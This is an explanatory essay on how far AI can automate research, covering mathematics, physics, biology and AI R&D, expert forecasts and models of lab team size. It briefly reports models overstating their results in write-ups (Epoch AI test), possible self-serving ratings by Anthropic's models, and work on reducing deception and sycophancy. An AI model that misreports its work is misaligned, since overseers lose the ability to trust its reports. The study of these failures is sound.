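Scientists know how to do many things that they cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. No laboratory succeeded from written instructions alone, and those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working laser. An AI system that has learned mostly from text starts in the same position as the laboratories that had only written instructions. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its models lack this tacit knowledge, such as how to get a cell line to grow.

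One remedy is to write more of it down. Scientists now give their AI agents "skills", often simple text files that describe how to perform a task and what to produce. Natasha Latysheva, a computational biologist at the company, has turned parts of her research process into such files. But she works on a computer, where every action is already a command. A text file for cell culture can contain only what the biologist can explain.

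Robotic laboratories are a stronger reply. A robot's movements are already specified as instructions, so a procedure that works on one robot can run on an identical one without any apprenticeship. A robot could also work all 168 hours of the week, while a technician works about 40, so at the same speed it would handle 4.2 times as many samples. Suppose that half of the 20 laboratory weeks in the example are spent handling samples and the other half waiting for cells to grow. The handling would shrink from ten weeks to 2.4, and the whole project would go 7.6 times as fast instead of 4.8. The new limit would be ten times, because the cells would still need ten weeks to grow.

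Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, and the US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them. Yet DeepMind's own essay describes these laboratories as expensive, early in development and suited only to some fields. They fit work that repeats the same few operations on thousands of samples. Fieldwork and animal surgery are harder to automate, because the conditions change each time, and someone still has to work out each new procedure before a robot can copy it.

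### Judgment about which questions matter

Iyer regards "research taste", the ability to choose well which problems to work on, as the main bottleneck. Neel Nanda, who works on AI at Google DeepMind, thinks people learn taste from experience, partly as intuition and partly as explicit knowledge of a field. If so, AI could learn it too, but training data are scarce. It can take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and nobody can rerun the history of a field to see where another choice would have led. *Counterexample-driven autonomous research with application to excess radiated energy in a Z-pinch* (2026), a paper on AI-run research in plasma physics, cites evidence that ideas chosen by AI agents rarely hold up once someone tries them.

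Poor judgment about which ideas to test means that a laboratory must repeat the slow steps more often. If a fraction *q* of the ideas it tests are right, it needs on average 1/*q* tests for each success. That is five tests for a scientist whose ideas work one time in five, and 50 for an AI system whose ideas work one time in 50. Such a system could slow the laboratory down even if it produced ideas instantly.

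Perhaps people can keep choosing the research questions. Choosing a question takes far less time than answering it, and one scientist could set a thousand agents to work on a good one. This works best for the big choices at the start of a project. Scientists also make many smaller choices along the way, such as whether an odd measurement reflects a discovery or a dirty test tube, and agents that had to stop for each one would spend most of their time waiting for people.

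AI's choices are also sometimes better than an expert's. Gary Peltz at Stanford was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, or scarring of the liver. Peltz chose two candidates, and Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist, a system of AI agents that proposes and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few for a fair comparison, and Google DeepMind chose which case to publicise, but the result is evidence against any claim that AI is in principle unable to make good choices.

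### The validation bottleneck

Co-Scientist's best-known success also shows why ideas alone are not enough. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before the team published its findings, Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist, which produced five explanations within two days and ranked the team's own hypothesis first. He thought that having the idea at the start would have saved years, and he was probably right. But he could recognise the correct answer only because his team had already done the experiments. Another laboratory would still have had a lot of work to do to test the five hypotheses.

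If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month and AI proposes 100, the backlog grows by 90 a month. Doubling the proposals would lengthen the backlog without adding discoveries, though ranking the hypotheses better would help. The scientists Codreanu and colleagues surveyed already report a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and substantial demand for checking AI's output.

Slow tests also make it harder to train better systems. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biomedicine with mathematics and program search, where a computer can check a candidate solution almost instantly and at negligible cost, so a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the best. A biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, since a failure may mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the cells were unhealthy. AI systems in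 biology therefore have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy.

Mathematics is a counterexample to most of the arguments in this section. It needs no experiments, and formal proof removes most of the work of checking results. Fast checks can also partly replace taste, because a system can try thousands of approaches and keep the one that works. The same is true of parts of computer science. These fields could be nearly fully automated while biology is still limited by how fast cultures grow, so a single date for the automation of "science" may obscure a gap of many years between fields.

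People still have to absorb the results. Thang Luong, who led work on an AI prover at Google DeepMind, expects "proof indigestion" as breakthroughs arrive faster than mathematicians can review them. Even in machine learning, where most experiments run on computers, more papers now need human attention. Submissions to the main track of NeurIPS, a leading conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 30,709 in 2026. The preprint server arXiv has begun to limit how many papers an author can submit each month.

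### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists have a further reason to doubt that more research labour will bring proportionally more progress. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, treats the growth rate of a technology as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The density of computer chips doubled about every two years for decades, but by the end of that period sustaining this rate took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution had fallen about 18-fold. The paper finds similar declines in research productivity for crop yields and medicine, and estimates that across the US economy research productivity halves about every 13 years.

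Suppose AI raises research effort fivefold and effort stays constant after that. Suppose also that new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so that research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress at the old pace. Research would at first go five times as fast. After about 15 years, it would have made 30 years' worth of progress and slowed to its old pace.

The weak assumption is that research effort stays constant. Companies can add AI researchers by adding computers, and if the number doubled every year or two, it would grow much faster than research productivity falls when it halves every 13 years. The economists' finding is therefore a good reason to expect a one-time gain to fade, but it is little help in predicting when AI will take over the work. The finding is also based on proportional growth, so a field that produced the same number of useful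 improvements each year would show falling productivity even if no improvement had become harder to find.

Iyer describes a related model of AI agents by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, which compares improvements to an algorithm to apples on a tree. A robot picks every apple up to a certain height, including some that people had missed, but can reach no higher. A person picks some low apples and some high ones. After each has picked four, the robot is stuck because its tree has no easy apples left.

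As of March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of skilled human work. Running an agent twice did not give two weeks' worth, because the first run had already found the easy improvements. Multiplying the gain from one run by the number of runs would therefore badly overestimate the total. The reply is that each new AI model can find improvements that earlier ones could not, and *time horizons* have grown quickly since March. If that continues, the gains from successive AI models could add up even though the gains from repeated runs do not. Cunningham and Shetty's model leaves open how much improvement is possible and how quickly AI models will get better at finding it.

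### Surveys of AI researchers

Large surveys have given later dates than most company leaders do. AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. It asked some when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the most recent forecasts, from a separate panel surveyed in April and May 2026.

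| Who answered | Event | Median year | Other points on the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 | |
| AI researchers, 2022 | Machines better at every occupation | 2164 | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 | 10% by 2027 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better at every occupation | 2116 | 10% by 2037 |
| Expert panel, 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 25% by 2039, 75% by 2065 |
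| Superforecasters, 2026 | Same as the row above | 2047 | |

The 69-year gap between the two answers from 2023 is strange, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do every occupation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, attributes the later date to the time the economy needs to adopt the machines. But the question was when such machines *could* be built, whether or not employers used them, so the wording is a likelier cause. "Task" may suggest something short and self-contained, such as translating a page, while "occupation" suggests a surgeon's whole job. Each person answered only one version, so nobody had to reconcile the two. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools both versions, giving a 20% chance by 2048 and 80% by 2103,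 and advises against quoting a single median.

The answers are also unstable. Between 2022 and 2023, the medians moved 13 and 48 years earlier. They seem to have moved earlier again since then, as the latest report in the series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, is subtitled "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought".

The 2026 panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much as the professional. The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, and their median date of 2050 assumes that it does. Without that assumption, the date by which AGI is more likely than not to have arrived is about 2057.

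This panel has a poor record of predicting near-term progress. In late 2025 its median expert expected AI to score 33% on a set of very hard programming problems by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. These errors concern coding, where results are easy to check and AI has advanced fastest. They are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier for desk work, but a weaker one for work that depends on experiments.

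Opinion also depends on where people work. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on a July 2025 workshop, some observers regard AI's use in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of US workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff may see unreleased models, which gives them better evidence, but they also do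 a lot of their work in code and may generalise too readily from it.

These groups forecast when machines would beat people at every task, or at nearly all desk work in every profession. Both are much harder than doing most research work, for which none of the groups gave a date. Someone could accept a median near 2050 for either and still expect AI to do most research in mathematics or computer science decades earlier.

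## What AI has done in research so far

The two views imply different track records. If AI is about to do most research work, its successes should be spreading from mathematics and code into other fields, and people should be doing less in each project. If slow experiments and scarce judgment hold AI back, its successes should be mostly where a computer can check the answer, and people should still be choosing the questions and running the laboratories. Telling which is happening requires knowing what the AI did and what people did for each result.

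### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and if the hypothesis holds, the error is never much larger than the square root of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is off by at most about 1.1 million. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, but nobody knew how to prove it.

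According to a profile on a Chinese news site, *用Claude证明黎曼猜想的90后数学家，收到了致命威胁* (听雨, 2026), Alpöge had prepared for the problem since his student days by learning any mathematics that might one day help. The work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November 2026. It built on earlier work by AI, since *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the first step on Alpöge's timeline is an idea OpenAI announced on 6 October.

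The profile describes how Alpöge usually worked on hard problems. He chose a problem, had many agents running an internal version of Claude pursue directions he picked, and sent promising results to a few outside experts, whose comments shaped the next round. Sometimes Claude returned thousands of pages that even specialists struggled to read, and Alpöge used another AI model to turn them into ordinary mathematics.

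The proof is based on an argument that the Soviet mathematician Stepanov made for an easier version of the hypothesis, about equations in finite number systems. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial with a repeated zero at every solution, as (*x* − 1)³ has a triple zero at *x* = 1. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. So if each of *N* solutions gives a zero repeated *m* times, *N* is at most *D*/*m*. More repetition gives a tighter limit. But repeated zeros depend on derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing quite like a derivative.

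By his own account, Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simplified setting and found the place in the whole-number problem where similar tricks might work. Claude then got further than he had. In place of repeated zeros, the proof uses a chain of "theta lifts", operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift imitates some of the repetition. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over the numbers up to *X*, or about a million lifts for a sum up to a trillion. Alpöge wrote that this line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and that there were tens of such moments. The timeline Claude compiled afterwards fits this account, dating eight of its 20 steps to 15 November, the day before the work ended.

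Observers disagree about how much Alpöge contributed, and most of the evidence is his own statement. Some commenters online think that Claude proved the theorem and Alpöge only started it. *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's running column on mathematics and AI, says that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, contrasts it with the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. Those problems were less famous and probably easier, so they don't show that Claude could have proved the theorem without Alpöge. Running the same model on the Riemann hypothesis with no guidance would be a better test.

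Checking the proof took much less human work than finding it. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the Lean community's checks on his university's servers and extended them to all five theorems in the release, which include a generalised form of the hypothesis. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled and that a second, independently written kernel accepted the nearly 1.5 million declarations behind the theorems. He ran the checks with Anthropic's own coding agent, but the result doesn't depend on Anthropic's judgment, because fixed programs produce it and anyone can rerun his scripts. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, which also passed.

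Explaining the proof is harder. Alpöge admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around it. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked it last of three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had digested them. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) expects the digestion to take some time. By 22 November Rubinstein had a 265-page draft guide, written with three AI systems, but it still assumed 13 steps without proof.

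AI also sped up the checking of a human's attempted proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Masullo had written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it. AI may therefore ease the *validation bottleneck* as well as add to it, at least for written mathematics.

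### The matrix multiplication exponent

The schoolbook method for multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices (tables of numbers) needs *n*³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A large matrix can be split into four blocks, so the same method works on the blocks, then on the blocks within them, and so on. The work then grows as *n* to the power log₂ 7, or about 2.81. Over the following decades researchers lowered this exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

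In October 2026 OpenAI released a matrix multiplication method that came from an unnamed internal model. The method has an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling the matrix size *n* multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with about 5.2 for the previous record and 8 for the schoolbook method. The exponent only describes how the work grows for very large matrices, so a lower exponent doesn't mean that computers will multiply matrices faster in practice.

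In November the company released a proof that no method can do better. Such a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, including those nobody has thought of. This one also contradicts the long-standing conjecture that the exponent is 2, whereas the Riemann proof confirmed what mathematicians already believed. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes a 111-page preprint with a machine-checked proof of part of the argument.

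The preprint credits only "OpenAI", so outsiders can't tell who chose the problem, how many attempts failed or how much the staff contributed. After the October release, Rafael Pass published an independent version of the faster method. On 27 October, Shpilka (2026) explained the method to mathematicians in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. This explanation came about three weeks after the release, which suggests that some AI results are much easier to understand than the Riemann proof.

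### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physics also consists largely of calculation, but physicists have no equivalent of Lean to certify most of their answers. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested AI on 50 research calculations whose solutions were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised them. Each problem was well defined, had a final answer to compare with the human one, and would typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. The graders first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

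The sample was only 50 problems, so the model's true success rate on such calculations could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Even the low end is far above the 50% success rate that METR uses for its *time horizons*. If each step succeeded 98% of the time, ten unchecked steps in a row would all succeed about 82% of the time.

People wrote the questions, though, and getting a physics problem into a well-defined form can take longer than solving it. The test didn't measure whether the model would have noticed that a calculation was worth doing, or known what a physicist should conclude from the answer. It is strong evidence that AI can do one step of theoretical physics, but weaker evidence that it can do the others.

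### A repeating pattern in DNA

Anthropic opened a molecular biology laboratory in 2026 and on 23 September announced what it called the laboratory's first discovery. According to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ*, Claude agents read the literature on a difficult problem, form hypotheses and write reports, and human scientists test what the reports propose. For this discovery, a system of 950 agents worked for 21 hours and found a repeating pattern around a known enzyme. Anthropic said that nobody had described the pattern before and that it was reminiscent of the one that led to the gene-editing technology CRISPR.

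The comparison angered some biologists. One wrote in a widely shared post that finding clusters of strange genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed. Critics also pointed to earlier research on the subject and accused Anthropic of exaggerating.

The history of CRISPR supports the biologists. Researchers in Japan reported its repeats in 1987, but no one showed how to turn the system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA until 2012. In between, researchers had to find out what the repeats were for and which enzymes acted on them, mostly through laboratory experiments. Even if agents had found the repeats in 21 hours, the later work would still have taken most of those 25 years. Narrowing millions of sequences to a few candidates is still useful, especially if the agents can do it every day, but the laboratory would then soon have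 more candidates than its scientists could test.

People also ran the experiments for Robin and Co-Scientist, the systems that proposed drugs for eye and liver disease. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey of the field, reports that few AI discoveries have been confirmed experimentally.

### What counts as an AI discovery

The argument over the DNA pattern is partly about credit. AI companies increasingly present their systems as discoverers rather than as instruments like the microscope. Their critics reply that new knowledge comes from many people working together with a growing set of tools, and that singling out one tool is misleading.

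Mathematicians have debated who deserves credit for results produced by AI. Thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration of June 2026, which holds that credit and responsibility belong to people, not to automated systems. In May, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry by finding a counterexample. Tim Gowers, a Fields medalist, noted that the model used substantial mathematics by people, but he thought that no human deserved credit for the solution itself.

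David Holmes, a coauthor of the declaration, told Quanta Magazine that a paper's author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about it and would be embarrassed if someone found a mistake. AI can now do the first two, but nobody has settled who should take on the other two roles. OpenAI has signed its recent mathematical papers as a company, Anthropic has listed Claude as an author, and Google DeepMind still lists its researchers.

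RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025), a commentary that predates most of these results, predicted that such disputes would last. It argued that correct results are easy to produce but important ones are hard, and that what a field considers important depends partly on fashion. This objection does not apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians had agreed on its importance long before computers existed. The commentary also set a stricter standard, under which a result must offer a new idea that makes a person say "I get it now" and build on it. The Riemann proof does not meet that standard yet. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's explanation "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. The faster method for multiplying matrices comes closer, since other people have explained it.

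For forecasting, the amount of human work left matters more than who deserves credit. Claude could deserve all the credit for an idea in biology that still needs ten years of experiments. AI could also do most of the work on a question by answering it in an afternoon, even if a scientist deserved all the credit for asking it.

### AI research

The case for early dates rests on AI research, where the companies' own figures are striking. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic said in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times its 2024 level. Its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead of writing code line by line.

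However, the amount of code written is a poor measure of research, because AI often writes far more than a task needs. The Riemann proof, for example, shrank by a factor of more than 200 within five days. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving 1.9 times as fast as before is a better measure. The gap between 1.9 and 45 would make sense if writing code was never what mainly held researchers back.

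A September 2026 post by Anthropic on measuring the pace of AI development comes closer to measuring research itself. The company estimated that in August Claude led 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the share followed an S-shaped curve at that rate, it would pass half in October, and Claude would then be leading most AI research and development at one company. But Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and a model may overestimate how much of a project another copy of itself has led.

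Independent tests are less favourable. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence that they can invent one.

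In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that human authors had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors judged the results and rejected both. Two projects are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that an agent can complete every technical step of a study and still not produce acceptable research.

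The outcome was different when the agents had a number to improve. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen and colleagues, August 2026) describes agents at Anthropic that did alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. However, people had already identified the failures and found ways to measure them, which is a large part of alignment research.

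Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested judgment more directly in *TASTE*, asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, and they estimated that a human would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about one time in 25. When Wang (2026) reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Either the models can't tell which proposals experts prefer or they have consistent preferences of their own. Either way, a laboratory could not yet leave the choice of projects to them.

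This conflicts with the preliminary result in which Claude Opus 5 matched experts at choosing research directions, probably because the earlier test used questions with checkable answers, while the TASTE labels are expert opinions. Experts can be wrong about which research will produce useful results, so a model that disagrees with them may not always have worse judgment, though it would take years of results to find out.

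### Older scores in other sciences

The results in the AI Index look more discouraging than any of these. On PaperArena, which asks questions that require working through scientific papers, the best AI agent scored 38.8%, against 83.5% for experts with PhDs. AI models scored about 17% on BixBench, which uses real analyses of biological data, and below 20% on ReplicationBench, where they had to reproduce published astrophysics papers. On UnivEarth, a test about observations of the Earth, agents answered 33% of the questions correctly, and their code failed 58% of the time.

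These scores are out of date. The best agent on PaperArena used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025, and all of the 2026 results described here came from later models. Scores can change very quickly over such a period. Todd's forecast for FrontierMath, for example, was too low by a factor of almost three. The Index therefore gives only a lower limit for what AI can do now.

The same generation of models beat the average human chemist on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but could not reproduce most published research. Answering a well-posed question was already much easier for AI than completing a research project, and later results show the same contrast.

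### Which steps and fields have moved

AI has made the most progress on the middle stage of a research project, where someone has set a target and what remains is to find a proof, do a calculation, write code or search data. The mathematical results that OpenAI obtained from a single prompt are the closest so far to *automated research*, provided that someone has checked them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took more human work, and the results in biology are all much further from automated research. Checking has also become much faster, but mainly in mathematics.

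AI has taken over much less of the first step of a project, choosing the question. Riemann posed his problem in 1859, physicists wrote the 50 calculations, and people defined the ten alignment failures. There is no good evidence in these cases that AI chose a question that experts then agreed was important. At the end of a project in biology, people still test what AI proposes.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI risk, thinks that the limits won't hold. Before November, one could suspect that the famous problems AI solved just happened to be easy for it. The Riemann hypothesis answers that suspicion well, because people had named it in advance as a warning sign. Yudkowsky expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything that can be definitely tested, including improving AI. But a new training method can also be tested, and AI did poorly when Epoch AI asked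 for one. This may be because each trial of a training method takes far more computing power and time than checking a step of a proof in Lean.

Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, raises the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems doesn't extend far beyond mathematics and coding. The tests of research judgment are evidence for this, but the physics scores are evidence against a strict version of it, since those answers weren't backed by formal proofs.

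The record therefore supports early dates for automating mathematics, theoretical computer science and other work that consists of well-defined calculations, and later dates for experimental biology. AI research, on which the forecasts of early dates depend, lies in between. AI already does most of the engineering there, at least at Anthropic, but it has not shown that it can choose the projects or reliably invent new methods. Epoch AI's result may not last long, because newer versions of the models it tested have since been released. The weak results on TASTE are harder to attribute to old models, because the newer ones did no better.

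## What automation would change for scientists

As AI spreads beyond the middle stage of research projects, scientists might lose their jobs, each run far more research, or spend their time on the parts AI still does badly. The outcome depends on how much of the work still needs people and on how much extra research anyone will pay for.

### Replaced, in charge or reassigned

The argument that AI would replace scientists follows from the early forecasts. If AI could do all white-collar work, as the AI Futures Project thinks it may before 2028, a university would have little reason to pay people for desk research that AI does better and more cheaply. Few writers on science predict this outright, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) comes close. It proposes that governments build computing clusters for basic research by AI scientists, with software allocating the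 computing time at machine speed and human oversight "if and when necessary".

Many researchers who already use AI agents expect to direct them rather than do the work themselves. A coding agent can clean a dataset, run the regressions and save finished tables. In *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, the political scientist Tom Pepinsky (2026) predicts a major shift in how his colleagues approach empirical work. Brookings' *The train has left the station* describes how its research team used agents to turn a bare-bones version of a statistical method into fully functional software within a month. The team agrees with a colleague that agents are coming for the social sciences "like a freight train".

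People may keep the job of directing AI agents because the agents work better under someone who knows the subject. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with a coding agent that the company sells. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. But people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, so programming skill may be losing value.

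Others expect scientists to move to the work that AI does worst. In *Why AI is not replacing scientists* (Fullerton, 2026), three postdoctoral fellows at the University of Waterloo discuss why science still needs people. The article argues that a scientist's role of asking questions and designing experiments "will never change". AI's poor results on research judgment support this for now, but they do not show that it will always be true. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that AI will create more checking work rather than reduce total labour.

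*Artificial intelligences and human scientists exhibit complementary strengths in theory building* (2026) suggests leaving simple predictions to AI and crowds of non-experts, and saving experts for problems that neither can solve. In its crowdsourced project, people were better at exploring unlikely ideas, while AI handled complexity better and gave up old theories more readily. The paper predicts that several scientists sharing one strong AI may outperform one scientist with many AIs, which would be a reason to doubt that scientists will end up working alone, each directing AIs. The evidence comes from only one project, and some of the human contributors may not have tried very hard.

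### Why teams might grow before they shrink

Scientists could also direct AI agents for a time before AI replaces them. In *AI and the Research Team*, the economist Johan Fourie (2026) models a laboratory with one leader, who supplies judgment, and members who carry out the tasks. In the model, AI increases the need for members by making research cheaper, so that the laboratory takes on more, but reduces that need by doing tasks that members used to do.

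In the model, the leader's attention is limited, so each extra unit of research is worth less than the one before. If *X* is the amount of research, its value is proportional to *X*^β, with β between 0 and 1. AI does a task at a fraction *r* of what a member costs. If AI does a share *s* of the tasks, the cost of a unit of research falls from 1 to

c = 1 − (1 − r)s

The laboratory expands until one more unit would cost more than it is worth, which makes *X* proportional to c^(−1/(1 − β)). Members do the remaining share of the tasks, 1 − *s*, so their number is proportional to (1 − *s*) × *X*.

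Fourie's benchmark values are β = 0.6 and *r* = 0.1. For a laboratory that starts with four members, they give these results:

| Share of tasks done by AI | Cost per unit of research | Amount of research | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.55 | 4.5 | 9 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 24 | 19 |
| 93% | 0.17 | 88 | 26 |
| 99% | 0.11 | 255 | 10 |
| 100% | 0.10 | 316 | 0 |

At first the laboratory expands faster than AI replaces people, so its team grows. Near full automation the team shrinks, because going from 98% to 99% of tasks automated halves the work left for members but cuts costs only slightly. Team size peaks when the automated share is *s* = (β − *r*)/(β(1 − *r*)), or about 93%. If people must do more than about 7% of a field's tasks, automation stops before that point and teams only grow. Under the model, laboratories shrink to one person only where AI can do everything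 except the leader's job. Organic chemistry, where most of the work is physical, would get larger teams.

At the peak, the laboratory does 88 times as much research at a sixth of the original unit cost, so it spends almost 15 times as much as before. A laboratory with a fixed grant could not increase its spending. Its membership would be proportional to (1 − *s*)/*c* and would shrink from the start, from four people to 3.6 when AI does half of the tasks and about two when it does 90%. Whether laboratories grow for a time may therefore depend on research funders as much as on AI.

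### How far the forecast rests on assumptions

Fourie also forecasts when teams will peak in fields where AI could do all of the members' tasks.

| Assumption about adoption | Median date of the peak | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratories use AI as soon as it is capable | Early 2027 | Mid-2026 to early 2028 |
| Adoption and publication take six months to two years | Mid-2028 | Mid-2027 to mid-2029 |
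| The same delay, but adoption stops at some level between 80% and 100% | Mid-2028, with a 50% chance of no peak | Mid-2027 to early 2030 |

Only one input, METR's *time horizon* for software tasks, is a measured trend. Fourie chose the ranges for the other inputs himself and lists them in the supplement to *AI and the Research Team*. They include β, the relative price of AI, the delay and the length of a typical research task, which he puts at two to 24 hours. He assumes that if AI has a time horizon of *a* hours and a typical task takes *h* hours, AI can do a share *a*/(*a* + *h*) of the tasks.

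The result depends heavily on this last assumption. With METR's November horizon of 27 hours and a typical task length of seven hours, AI could already do 79% of the members' work in these fields. The ranges in the table don't include the possibility that the formula is wrong. The result is also very sensitive to adoption. The chance of any peak is 11% if laboratories never automate more than 80% of the tasks, and 79% if that limit is 95%.

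The dated forecast, which Fourie plans to test in 2030, covers only algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science. Among 2,279 lead scientists with 36,186 preprints up to December 2025, he detected no difference in how team size changed between those who do more physical work and those who do less. He treats this as a baseline, because coding agents spread only at the end of 2025. Other evidence conflicts. *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) links AI-assisted writing to smaller teams of authors, while Moh Hosseinioun, Brian Uzzi and Henrik Fosse found larger teams in grant proposals involving AI. Both findings are consistent with a model in which teams first grow and then shrink, so neither tests it well.

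### Tasks and research assistants since 2022

The journal PLOS ONE requires authors to state who did what, using 14 standard roles. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) compared these statements in 117,211 papers published from 2018 to 2025. After ChatGPT's release in late 2022, fewer people worked on each task than earlier trends implied, and authors specialised more. The changes were mostly in newly formed teams, which had no established division of labour.

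The raw changes are small. Between 2018–19 and 2024–25, the average number of people who worked on a paper's ideas and methods fell from 4.07 to 3.77, but teams also shrank, from 6.62 authors to 6.23. The average author still worked on 3.2 of the six broad kinds of task. The claim about specialisation therefore depends heavily on a projection of the trend from 2018–2021, years that include the pandemic. The study also had no comparison group of scientists without access to AI.

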